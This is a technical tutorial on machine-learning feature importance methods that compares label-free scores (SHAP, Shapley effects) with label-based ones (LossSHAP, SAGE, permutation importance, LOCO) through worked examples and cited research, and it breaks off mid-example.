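# Feature importance with and without labels: when the two kinds of explanation of a trained network agree, and what to do when they do not

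## What an importance score is and where labels enter it

Feature importance methods explain a machine-learning model by giving each input a score, a number for how much that input matters. A bank can use these scores to see whether a credit model relies on income or on postcode, and a biologist can use them to see which genes influence a model's classification of tumours.

An input can matter to a model in two ways. It can help the model reach the right answer, and measuring that takes examples with recorded right answers, called labels. It can also change the model's output, whether towards the right answer or away from it, and measuring that takes only the model and some examples, which need no labels. Anyone with labelled examples can compute both kinds of score for the same model, and the two rankings sometimes disagree.

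### A network, its labels and its errors

A neural network is a function $f$ with many adjustable settings. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Its output $f(x)$ is the prediction, either a single number or one number for each possible class. The label $y$ is the recorded correct answer for that input. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far the prediction is from the label. For numerical answers, the usual loss is the squared error, $(f(x) - y)^2$.

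Training adjusts the network's internal settings until the average loss over many labelled examples is low. The settings then stay fixed, and the network makes predictions for inputs that have no label. The two kinds of importance score differ in whether explaining the trained network requires labels again.

Take a network that predicts how many days longer or shorter than average a patient will stay in hospital. It has two features: surgery (+1 for major, −1 for minor) and ward (+1 for ward A, −1 for ward B). Training has left it computing

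$$f(x) = 3 \cdot \text{surgery} + \text{ward}.$$

The ward does not actually affect how long patients stay. Patients stay three days longer than average after major surgery and three days less after minor surgery. Half the patients have major surgery and half are in ward A, and the two are independent. The network has learned a false pattern in which the ward shifts every prediction by a day, and each shift is an error.

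### Three choices behind a score

Most importance scores come from comparing how the network behaves with and without a feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods work this way and that three choices define each one.

One choice is how to remove a feature. A network expects all its inputs, so an analyst has to simulate the absence of one. Some methods replace it with zero or another fixed value. Others use values drawn at random from other examples, or drawn from the feature's distribution given the features still present, so that a patient two metres tall is not assigned a toddler's weight. Others train a new network without the feature. Each method gives a function $F(x_S)$, which is the prediction when the network has only the features in the set $S$. Draws that depend on the remaining features give $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid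 X_S = x_S]$, the average prediction over all inputs that agree with $x$ on $S$. In the hospital example the two features are unrelated, so both kinds of draw give the same answer, and a missing feature contributes its average, which is zero.

Another choice is which quantity to measure as features are added or removed. Covert and colleagues write it as a set function $u(S)$, which assigns one number to every set $S$ of available features. That number might be the prediction, its error, or the average error over a thousand patients.

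What remains is how to summarise. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible sets, far too many numbers to show anyone. The cheapest summary takes away one feature from the full set and records the drop, $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$, where $D$ is the set of all features. A more thorough one is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games:

$$\phi_i(u) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big).$$

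The bracket is the gain from adding feature $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. The weights turn the sum into an average over all the orders in which the features can be added. Two features have only two orders, so each Shapley value is the mean of the gain when the feature is added first and the gain when it is added second.

The choices are independent, and any combination gives a workable method. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing them. Independence also means that a label can enter the formula for a score only through the quantity the analyst watches. The removal step works on the network and its inputs, and the summary step uses only the values $u(S)$, regardless of how they were computed.

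A method that removes features by training new networks uses labels to train them, even when it then measures only a prediction. An early version of a method called IME, from 2009, works this way. Its formula contains no label, but running it requires a labelled training set.

Removal and summary also affect the score. The description of the software package *xplainfi* (2026) stresses that a loss-based score measures importance under one particular intervention, such as shuffling or refitting. Two label-based scores with the same loss can therefore differ. To isolate the effect of labels, one has to hold removal and summary fixed and vary only the quantity.

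### Four quantities to watch

SHAP, LossSHAP, SAGE and Shapley effects allow that comparison. All four are defined to remove features by drawing replacement values conditional on the remaining features, though practical versions often approximate this, and all four summarise the results with Shapley values.

SHAP watches a single prediction:

$$u_x(S) = F(x_S).$$

For a patient with major surgery in ward A, the hospital network predicts 0 with no features, 3 with surgery alone, 1 with ward alone and 4 with both. Each feature raises the prediction by the same amount whether it is added first or second, so the SHAP values are 3 for surgery and 1 for ward. The calculation does not use the patient's actual length of stay.

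LossSHAP watches the error of a single prediction:

$$v_{xy}(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y).$$

Because of the minus sign, the value rises when a feature reduces the error. The same patient's label is 3, so the squared errors are 9 with no features, 0 with surgery alone, 4 with ward alone and 1 with both. Adding the ward first moves the prediction from 0 towards 3 and cuts the squared error by 5. Adding it after surgery makes an exact prediction one day too high and raises the squared error by 1. The ward's score is the average of +5 and −1, which is 2, and surgery's score, calculated the same way, is 6. For a patient with major surgery in ward B, adding the ward moves the prediction away from the label in both orders, so the ward scores −4, while surgery scores 12.

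SAGE watches the average error over a whole dataset:

$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}_{XY}\big[\ell(F(X_S), Y)\big].$$

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* and proved that a feature's SAGE value is the average of its LossSHAP values over all examples. In the hospital, the patients with minor surgery mirror those with major surgery, so surgery's score is (6 + 12)/2 = 9 and the ward's is (2 − 4)/2 = −1, which means the network would do better without the ward.

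Shapley effects keep the dataset and the loss but put the network's own full prediction where the label stood:

$$w(S) = -\mathbb{E}_X\big[\ell(F(X_S), F(X))\big].$$

This quantity measures how closely the network with some features missing reproduces the network with all of them. Under squared error, when removal respects the remaining features, it can be written as $w(S) = \operatorname{Var}(F(X_S)) - \operatorname{Var}(f(X))$. The last term is the same for every $S$, so it cancels in the difference between any two values of $w$. The Shapley values therefore split the variance of the network's output among its features, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes. The hospital network's predictions have a variance of 10, of which surgery accounts for 9 and ward for 1.

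So the ward scores −1 with labels and +1 without them, and both scores are correct. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE under squared error becomes Shapley effects when the network's output replaces the label, so the two calculations differ in a single symbol.

The formula for $w$ also shows that a loss does not always involve labels. Writers often call label-based scores "loss-based", which is usually harmless, but a loss can also compare the network with itself. L2X, a method that selects the few features that best reproduce one prediction, makes this kind of comparison for a single input.

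### Local and global is a separate distinction

A local score explains one prediction, and a global score summarises the network's behaviour over a dataset. Either kind can be computed with or without labels. The table classifies the four methods by these two distinctions and gives their scores for the hospital network. The local row is for the patient with major surgery in ward A.

| | Without labels | With labels |
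|---|---|---|
| Local (one prediction) | SHAP: surgery 3, ward 1 | LossSHAP: surgery 6, ward 2 |
| Global (a dataset) | Shapley effects: surgery 9, ward 1 | SAGE: surgery 9, ward −1 |

Much of the literature considers only local explanations of predictions, such as SHAP, and global explanations of loss, such as SAGE, so the two distinctions look like one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) pairs local explanations with predictions and global ones with loss, and says that the literature has not explored global Shapley explanations of predictions. Shapley effects are explanations of this kind, and Covert and colleagues trace them to a 2014 paper by the statistician Art Owen. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents SAGE as the step from explaining one prediction to a global measure, but SAGE also changes what is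 explained from the prediction to the loss. The survey's heading for that passage is "Global Shapley Effects", although "Shapley effects" is the established name for the global method that doesn't use labels.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different two-by-two table, which sets local and global against "sensitivity" and "predictiveness". The predictiveness row includes permutation importance, which is the rise in a network's average error after shuffling one feature's values across examples. It also includes their own method, which fits a simple additive model to the network's outputs and reads each feature's importance from that model. Permutation importance needs labels and their method does not, so the row mixes the two kinds of explanation. They call their method the only local one that scores features by predictiveness. This is true if predictiveness means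 predicting the network's output, but if it means predicting the correct answer, LossSHAP arguably belongs in the same cell.

People most often overlook the local cell with labels, but it has practical uses. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a simulated deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last. The researchers trained it on one year of data and ran it on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they deliberately swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of the loss scores for room 6 showed when it began. Similar plots revealed a temporary fault in the electronic records that nobody had noticed. SHAP values of the prediction would have shown how much the room shifted the forecast, but not that the shift had become wrong. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also produces local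 scores that use labels. It groups examples in which a feature contributes similarly to predictive performance and gives every member the group's score.

The two columns also differ in how local scores add up to global ones. LossSHAP values average to SAGE values. SHAP values, with removal that respects the other features, average to exactly zero because the positive and negative values cancel. For example, the ward feature adds a day to the prediction in ward A and subtracts one in ward B. Analysts who want a global summary of SHAP therefore usually average the absolute values, a practice that Covert and colleagues call heuristic. This gives another label-free global score, distinct from Shapley effects.

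### Choosing an output is not using a label

A network that sorts photographs has one output for each class, so anyone explaining it must first choose which output to explain. This is called the target output. A saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance score, might show what raises the "cat" output or what raises the "dog" output, and for a photograph of both animals the two maps will usually differ. Choosing the target output requires knowing what the output stands for, but not what the photograph shows.

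Some papers blur the distinction between a target class and a label. In *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024) call feature attribution methods "inherently label-dependent" because they start from a specified target class. Yet they also write that such explanations assume the most probable class is the true one. A method that uses the network's top class as its target doesn't need a recorded label. For example, Rawal and colleagues explain how GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs. They include photographs where the model contradicts the dataset's label, and the map still explains the model's answer.

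Some networks learn from unlabelled data and output only a list of numbers that represents the input, with no number standing for anything a person could name. Such a network has no "cat" output to explain. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain a substitute output, $g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle$, which is the inner product of the original input's representation with that of an altered input $\tilde{x}$. This output is a single number, so any standard method can explain it. "Label-free" in their title means that the network has no outputs with known meanings. Their term therefore doesn't cover a SHAP map for "cat", although that map uses no recorded answer either.

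Whether an explanation uses labels can be unclear when someone has to choose which class to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that people who explain a classifier typically pick either the class with the highest predicted probability or the true class, if they know it. For a single photograph, the true class only determines which output is explained, and someone who had never seen the label could have chosen the same output. But a rule that always picks the true class uses labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so explaining the logarithm of that probability for every example amounts to LossSHAP. Doubtful cases can be settled by replacing the recorded labels with wrong ones and rerunning the whole procedure. If any score changes, the procedure uses labels.

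### The same division as three games

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, arrive at nearly the same division in different words. They borrow from game theory the habit of calling a set function a game, with the features as players and $\nu(S)$ as the payoff to a team $S$. Writing $F_S(x)$ for $F(x_S)$, they define three:

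- the local game, $\nu(S) = F_S(x_0)$, which is the prediction for one input $x_0$;
- the sensitivity game, $\nu(S) = \operatorname{Var}[F_S(X)]$, which is the variance of the prediction across inputs;
- the risk game, $\nu(S) = -\mathbb{E}[\ell(F_S(X), Y)]$, which is the average loss with its sign reversed.

SHAP belongs to the local game and Shapley effects to the sensitivity game. SAGE and permutation importance belong to the risk game, the only one of the three that uses labels. This scheme has no game for LossSHAP, so the scheme covers three of the four cells.

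Fumagalli and colleagues end their framework with four questions for practitioners: whether to explain a single instance or the model's general behaviour, whether to score features singly or in groups, how far the score should reflect the distribution of the data, and how far it should include interactions between features. None of these questions covers the choice between the two global games, although for the hospital network that choice alone changes the ward's score from +1 to −1.

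## Choosing the question before the method

"Which inputs matter?" can mean which inputs the network's output responds to, which inputs make the network accurate, or which inputs carry information about the real-world outcome that the labels record. In the hospital example, the ward matters only in the first sense.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes three people with different needs. A regulator checks whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician checks that a clinical model relies on biologically relevant features, and a developer wants to drop inputs that a model never uses. No single explanation can serve all of them. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) criticizes research papers for scarcely discussing how explanations relate to the questions people have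 about the world.

### Auditing for a forbidden input

Suppose a lender may not use an applicant's sex, and an auditor needs to know whether changing only the recorded sex ever changes the network's output. Whether past borrowers repaid doesn't matter here, because using sex breaks the rule even if it makes the predictions more accurate. The auditor therefore needs a label-free score. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a strict version of the test, in which a feature is irrelevant to a function if all pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature produce the same output.

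An audit's result also depends on how the auditor removes a feature. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. When they computed SHAP values by drawing replacements for the removed features independently of the remaining ones, body mass index scored zero. When the draws respected the correlations between features, it had a non-zero score even though the model doesn't use it. Independent draws therefore suit an auditor who wants to know which features the network uses. Correlated draws can help reveal a proxy, a permitted input that stands in for a forbidden one.

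Some fairness rules can only be checked with labels. Equalized odds, one of the criteria that Raskutti and colleagues discuss, requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome, so checking it requires knowing those outcomes.

### Deciding which measurements to keep collecting

A hospital that pays for a blood test wants to know whether the test reduces the network's errors, so it needs a label-based score. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* how a label-free score could mislead the hospital. They generated 20 random features and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then trained a model on a small sample, where it picked up chance patterns. SHAP showed which features the model relied on. Permutation importance on held-out data, meaning labelled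 examples not used in training, showed that all 20 were irrelevant. An auditor checking what the model relies on would want the SHAP result, but a hospital deciding which features to collect should use permutation importance and collect none of the 20.

A hospital that drops a test will probably retrain its network, and the remaining features may make up for the missing test. The most relevant score then compares the lowest error achievable with the test to the lowest error achievable without it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of house prices, where floor area and number of rooms contain overlapping information. Dropping either might reduce accuracy only slightly, even if dropping both would reduce it a lot.

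### Learning about the world

A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease uses the network only to learn about the disease. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. SHAP values that respected the correlations between genes recovered more of the 40 than SHAP values computed with independent draws. For loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, independent draws worked better. Both versions are label-free, so a label-free score can help answer a question about the world if the network has learned the real relationships well.

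"Carries information about the outcome" is itself ambiguous. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, distinguish three associations between a feature $X_j$ and an outcome $Y$, where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of":

- unconditional association, $X_j \not\perp Y$: the feature on its own helps to predict the outcome;
- association conditional on all other features, $X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_{-j}$: the feature still helps when every other feature is known;
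- association conditional on a chosen set, $X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_G$: the feature still helps when the features in the set $G$ are known.

A doctor with several biomarkers might care about three kinds of association between a biomarker and a disease. An unconditional association shows that the two are linked. Conditioning on all the other biomarkers shows whether the best possible prediction requires measuring this one. Conditioning on a chosen set, such as a few cheaper biomarkers, shows whether that set could replace it.

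Two examples from Ewald and colleagues show that a feature can have one of these associations without the other. In the exclusive-or example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips, and $y$ is 1 if exactly one of them is heads. Knowing one coin leaves the odds of $y$ at fifty-fifty, but the two coins together determine $y$. Each coin therefore has a conditional association with $y$ but no unconditional one. In the noisy-copy example, $y$ equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus a little random error. The copy predicts $y$ well on its own but adds nothing once $x_1$ is known, so it has an unconditional association but no conditional one.

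This is why no single score can reveal more than one of the associations. For each coin, a measure of unconditional association must be zero and a measure of conditional association must be nonzero. For the noisy copy, the unconditional measure must be nonzero and the conditional one zero. The remaining pair of associations differ when we add an unrelated third feature to the coins. Given only that feature, $x_1$ still does not help predict $y$, but given all the other features, it determines $y$.

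Each association has its own test by retraining:

- For unconditional association, an analyst compares a model trained on the feature alone with the best constant prediction.
- For association given all other features, the comparison is between a model trained on everything and one trained on everything except the feature.
- For a chosen set, it is between models trained on the set with and without the feature.

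Ewald and colleagues show that if the models are the best possible under squared error or cross-entropy, any difference in error proves the association. Finding no difference proves there is no association only under cross-entropy. The best prediction under squared error is the average outcome, so squared error can miss a feature that affects only how widely outcomes scatter around that average.

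A SAGE value is harder to interpret, even for the best possible model. It averages over every set of features, so a non-zero value shows only that the feature is informative given some set, but not which one. An analyst interested in unconditional association may not need a network, since a standard statistical test can compare the feature with the labels directly. None of these associations establishes a cause. For example, a symptom can be strongly associated with a disease, yet treating the symptom may not affect the disease.

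### A feature that helps without being informative

It is tempting to think that a score computed from labels must at least reflect some link between the feature and the labels. A small example shows otherwise. Let a signal and some noise each be +1 or −1, decided by separate coin flips, and let

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad y = \text{signal}.$$

A network that computes $x_1 - x_2$ is always right, because the noise cancels. On its own, $x_2$ is useless, because $y$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of $x_2$. It becomes useful when combined with $x_1$. For example, when $x_1$ is 0, the signal and the noise must have opposite signs, so if $x_2$ is −1, $y$ must be +1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature.

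The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, is +1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so the two features matter equally by this label-free measure. The feature $x_2$ also matters by permutation importance, which uses the labels. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces each example's noise with another's, and the squared error becomes $(\text{noise} - \text{noise}')^2$, which is 0 half the time and 4 half the time. The average error therefore rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling $x_1$ raises it to 4, so $x_2$, which is independent of the label, gets half as much importance as $x_1$, which contains the signal.

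Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a version of this example with bell-shaped noise. SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) give the suppressor a non-zero score. One method that gives it zero, the linear activation pattern (Pattern), scores each feature by its covariance with the network's output. In the coin-flip version, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

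Unlike permutation importance, Pattern correctly shows that $x_2$ has no unconditional association with the outcome, even though it needs no labels. It succeeds because this network's output equals the label. In the hospital example, the output and the label differ. The covariance between ward and prediction is 1, so Pattern would wrongly indicate that the ward is associated with the outcome.

Suppressors also occur in realistic settings. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes raises the reading by 40, and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes in this example, but a large breakfast helps to explain a high reading. For the same reading, the best prediction therefore gives a lower chance of diabetes to a patient who ate more carbohydrates. The Shapley values for carbohydrates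 are negative, and a careless reader could conclude that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

The table compares the examples so far. In the last three rows, the network computes the exact answer.

| Feature | Output responds to it | Makes the network more accurate | Informative alone | Informative given the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward in the hospital | yes | no | no | no |
| One coin in the exclusive-or | yes | yes | no | yes |
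| Noisy copy | no | no | yes | no |
| Suppressor | yes | yes | no | yes |

The accuracy column matches the last column. Raskutti and colleagues prove this more generally for the best possible models, under a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. They show that leaving out a feature raises the lowest achievable error exactly when the feature is informative given the others. The two columns can differ for a real network because it may not use an informative feature.

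Researchers disagree about which association permutation importance reflects. Ewald and colleagues link it to unconditional association, but only under strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another. Reyero Lobo and colleagues link it to conditional association, because an ideal network does not use a feature that adds no predictive information beyond the other features. The exact networks in the table support the conditional view, because permutation importance is positive for the coin and the suppressor and zero for the noisy copy.

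Trained networks are not always ideal, though. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions that explained over 99% of the variance in new data. It contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, where $x_2$ was a near-perfect copy of $x_1$. The two parts cancel on real data, but shuffling one feature stops them cancelling, so both features received positive importance even though neither had any relation to the outcome.

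### The suppressor benchmark

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested how often explanation methods highlight suppressors. It used 100 synthetic datasets at each of five signal strengths. Each dataset contained 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels, split into two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, a random pattern unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A classifier could use the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left.

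The researchers trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and held out the other 200. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect. The researchers compared more than a dozen ways of scoring pixels, including the classifier's weights, two forms of permutation importance, SHAP, LIME, Pattern and several methods designed for neural networks. They counted a pixel as truly important only if it was statistically associated with the class.

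One measure of success was the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen important pixel above a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. LIME and both forms of permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while SHAP did moderately well. Pattern came close to 1 at the strongest signal. So did FIRM, another label-free method, which measures how much the average output varies with a feature. In an example dataset, permutation importance gave the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, more importance than the lower left corner, which held only the signal.

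The data were linear, and the researchers do not claim that the numbers apply to other settings. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) followed up in *XAI-TRIS* with one linear and three non-linear image tasks, and found that popular methods often did not do significantly better than random scores or simple edge detection.

Both results also depend on what the researchers counted as a correct answer. A method that accurately shows which pixels the classifier uses still scores lower for every distractor pixel it highlights. Cickovic and Serafino make a similar choice in *Explainability in machine learning* when they judge SHAP and permutation importance against the coefficients that generated their data.

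### Is a feature important if the network needs it?

One objection to the benchmark is that the classifier needs the distractor pixels to predict well. In the coin-flip example, the best network without $x_2$ has an average squared error of 0.5 instead of 0. If "important" means that the output responds to a feature or that accuracy depends on it, flagging $x_2$ is correct.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences a model can be useful, for example in debugging, but they reply that nobody can understand a model's behaviour without considering the data it learned from. Because $x_1$ contains the noise that $x_2$ records, the two cannot vary independently. Shuffling can pair an $x_1$ of 2 with an $x_2$ of −1, a combination that never occurs in the data. The network then outputs 3, although its outputs on real data are always +1 or −1.

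Haufe and colleagues add that the output of such a network is statistically independent of $x_2$. When the noise changes in reality, both features change and the prediction stays the same. This complicates the audit for a forbidden input. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but its blood marker has a different normal level in each sex. A diagnostic network may read the patient's sex only to subtract that difference. Deleting that input would make the predictions depend more on sex, because the marker still contains the difference. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers that use a watermark only to remove noise. Correcting such a model is unnecessary and could make it less accurate, but attribution scores alone cannot distinguish it from a model that uses the watermark as a shortcut.

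The reply is a good reason not to read a high score as evidence that a feature is linked to the outcome. It is a less convincing reason to define importance by unconditional association, because neither coin in the exclusive-or would then be important, although together they determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe concede that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, and propose using causal knowledge to decide which associations are misleading.

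Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the opposite definition, in which a feature has zero importance exactly when it adds no information to the rest. They criticise SAGE for crediting a feature that merely correlates with a useful one. Under their definition, a suppressor must receive some importance and a noisy copy must receive none. The benchmark requires zero importance for a suppressor but allows a noisy copy to have some. Which definition to use depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to keep recording sex for its diagnostic network should count sex, a suppressor, as important, but a researcher looking for risk factors for the disease should not.

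## Measuring importance with labels

Permutation importance, conditional permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out and SAGE all measure how a network's error over a dataset changes when a feature is missing. They remove the feature in different ways, so they can rank the same features differently. LossSHAP explains the error of a single prediction.

### Permutation importance

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a widely used Python library, gives the steps for computing the score:

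1. Measure the network's average error on labelled examples, preferably held-out ones.
2. Shuffle one feature's values across the examples, leaving the other features and the labels in place.
3. Measure the average error again.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the results and subtract the original error.

With $n$ examples and $R$ shuffles, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}^{(i,r)}), y^{(i)}\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big),$$

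where $\tilde{x}^{(i,r)}$ is example $i$ with the value of feature $j$ that it receives in shuffle $r$.

The network in the hospital example computes 3 · surgery + ward. In this shuffle of four patients' surgery values, patients 2 and 3 exchange theirs.

| Patient | Surgery | Ward | Label | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled surgery | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
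| 1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | +1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 49 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | +1 | 4 | 49 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 1 |

The average error rises from 1 to 25, so this shuffle gives surgery a score of 24. If patients 1 and 4 had swapped values instead, the score would have been 12. The six equally likely arrangements of the surgery column give scores of 0, 12, 18, 18, 24 and 36, which average 18.

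Shuffling the ward column never changes the average error, because each prediction is a day too high or too low both before and after the shuffle. The ward's permutation importance is therefore 0, although its SAGE value is −1. SAGE averages the prediction over the possible wards before measuring the error, so the false shifts cancel and the error disappears. Permutation importance measures the error of each shuffled prediction before averaging, so the shifts do not cancel. A feature can thus score 0 even when it makes the network's predictions worse.

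The method needs no extra training. The network runs over the dataset once, then once more for each shuffle of each feature, so 100 features with ten shuffles each take 1,001 runs. A negative score means shuffling the feature reduced the error. Small negative scores are often due to chance, but a large one suggests the network uses the feature wrongly, for example by lowering its prediction when it should raise it.

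Some software reverses the sign. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing company Pinterest that reports the change in performance, so the most important features have the most negative scores. Pinterest uses the system to find features to remove. Shuffling one feature may have little effect if others contain overlapping information, so the system also shuffles groups of low-scoring features together. For a model that evaluates search results, it proposed removing 32, 48 or 59 features. Shuffling each group appeared harmless, as did retraining the model without it, but a test on live users ruled out removing all 59. Pinterest chose to remove 48, or 43.2% of the model's features.

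### Conditional permutation importance

Ordinary shuffling can create impossible rows, such as retired children (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026). Conditional permutation importance avoids such rows by drawing each replacement value from the feature's distribution given all the other features. This removes only the information that the other features lack, so a feature that exactly copies another scores zero.

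The network runs the same number of times as before, but the analyst also needs a way to draw the replacements. The simplest option in *xplainfi* assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. It is fast but works only for numerical features. Decision trees and random forests can also handle categories, though forests take more computing than trees. Another option is knockoffs, artificial copies that keep a feature's relationships with the other features but carry no extra information about the label.

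This extra work makes the score easier to interpret. Ewald and colleagues show that if the draws are correct, a non-zero score implies that the feature is associated with the outcome given all the others, even if the network predicts poorly. On the linear model whose cancelling terms had made ordinary shuffling misleading, conditional permutation importance correctly identified the one feature that added information to the others.

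### Leave-one-covariate-out

"Covariate" is another word for feature, and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a new network without it. If $f_{-j}$ is the network trained without feature $j$, the score is

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Because the new network can make up for the missing feature, LOCO does not show how much the original network relies on it.

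With $d$ features, LOCO requires $d$ extra training runs. Training usually involves chance, so *xplainfi* recommends repeating each run and averaging the results. Arun and colleagues rejected the method for daily use at Pinterest, where models can have thousands of features. A negative score means that the network trained without the feature does better than the original. The feature may have been harmful, or the new training run may have been lucky.

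LOCO also fails when many features carry overlapping information. Covert and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Removing one pixel made almost no difference to a retrained network, so the scores were meaningless. They then trained networks on 1,500 random sets of pixels and checked whether sets with a higher total importance gave better performance. The correlation was −0.45 for LOCO, compared with 0.49 for both permutation importance and SAGE.

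### SAGE

With 20 features, an exact SAGE value already involves over a million sets, so Covert and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Pick a labelled example at random and put the features in a random order.
2. Start with no features, predict the average output and record the loss.
3. Add the next feature in the order. Fill in the features still missing with many random draws, average the network's predictions and record the new loss.
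4. Credit the fall in loss to the feature just added, and continue until all the features are present.
5. Repeat with new examples and orders, and average each feature's credits.

The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is about 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Averaging LossSHAP values over a dataset gives the same result, but in their experiments it took 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the network.

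The usual algorithm for SAGE draws the missing features independently of those already present. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *iSAGE* that when features are correlated, the result can differ significantly from SAGE as defined, and they offer both versions for streaming data. As with SHAP, independent draws give a score of zero to any feature the network ignores, but they can give two identical features different scores.

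SAGE values add up to the network's total improvement over always predicting its average output. In the hospital, surgery's 9 and the ward's −1 add up to an improvement of 8. When the draws are conditioned on the other features, the best possible network has no negative SAGE values under squared error or cross-entropy. A negative value therefore indicates a flaw in the network, the draws or the sample.

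A drop in a feature's SAGE value can also help find faulty data. Covert and colleagues used a model that predicts the results of a bank's marketing calls. When they added one to every month in the test data, the month feature's SAGE value dropped far below its value on correct data.

The table compares the four methods on the hospital network and on the coin-flip network, where $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. We use squared error and assume that retraining finds the best possible network.

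| Method | Main cost | Surgery | Ward | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | one run over the data per shuffle | 18 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | the same, plus a model of each feature | 18 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| LOCO | one training per feature | 8 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SAGE | many feature sets, each with many draws | 9 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The order of the features is the same in every row, but the scores are not comparable between rows. The suppressor $x_2$ scores eight times as high under permutation importance as under SAGE, although both use the same labels and the same loss.

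### LossSHAP

LossSHAP applies the SAGE calculation to one example and its label, so a feature that raises the probability of a class can still have a negative score.

Suppose a network that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs is given a photograph of a husky. When the whole photograph is hidden, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. Showing only the pointed ears raises it to 0.8, showing only the long muzzle lowers it to 0.2, and showing both leaves it at 0.5. The SHAP values for "cat" are therefore +0.3 for the ears and −0.3 for the muzzle.

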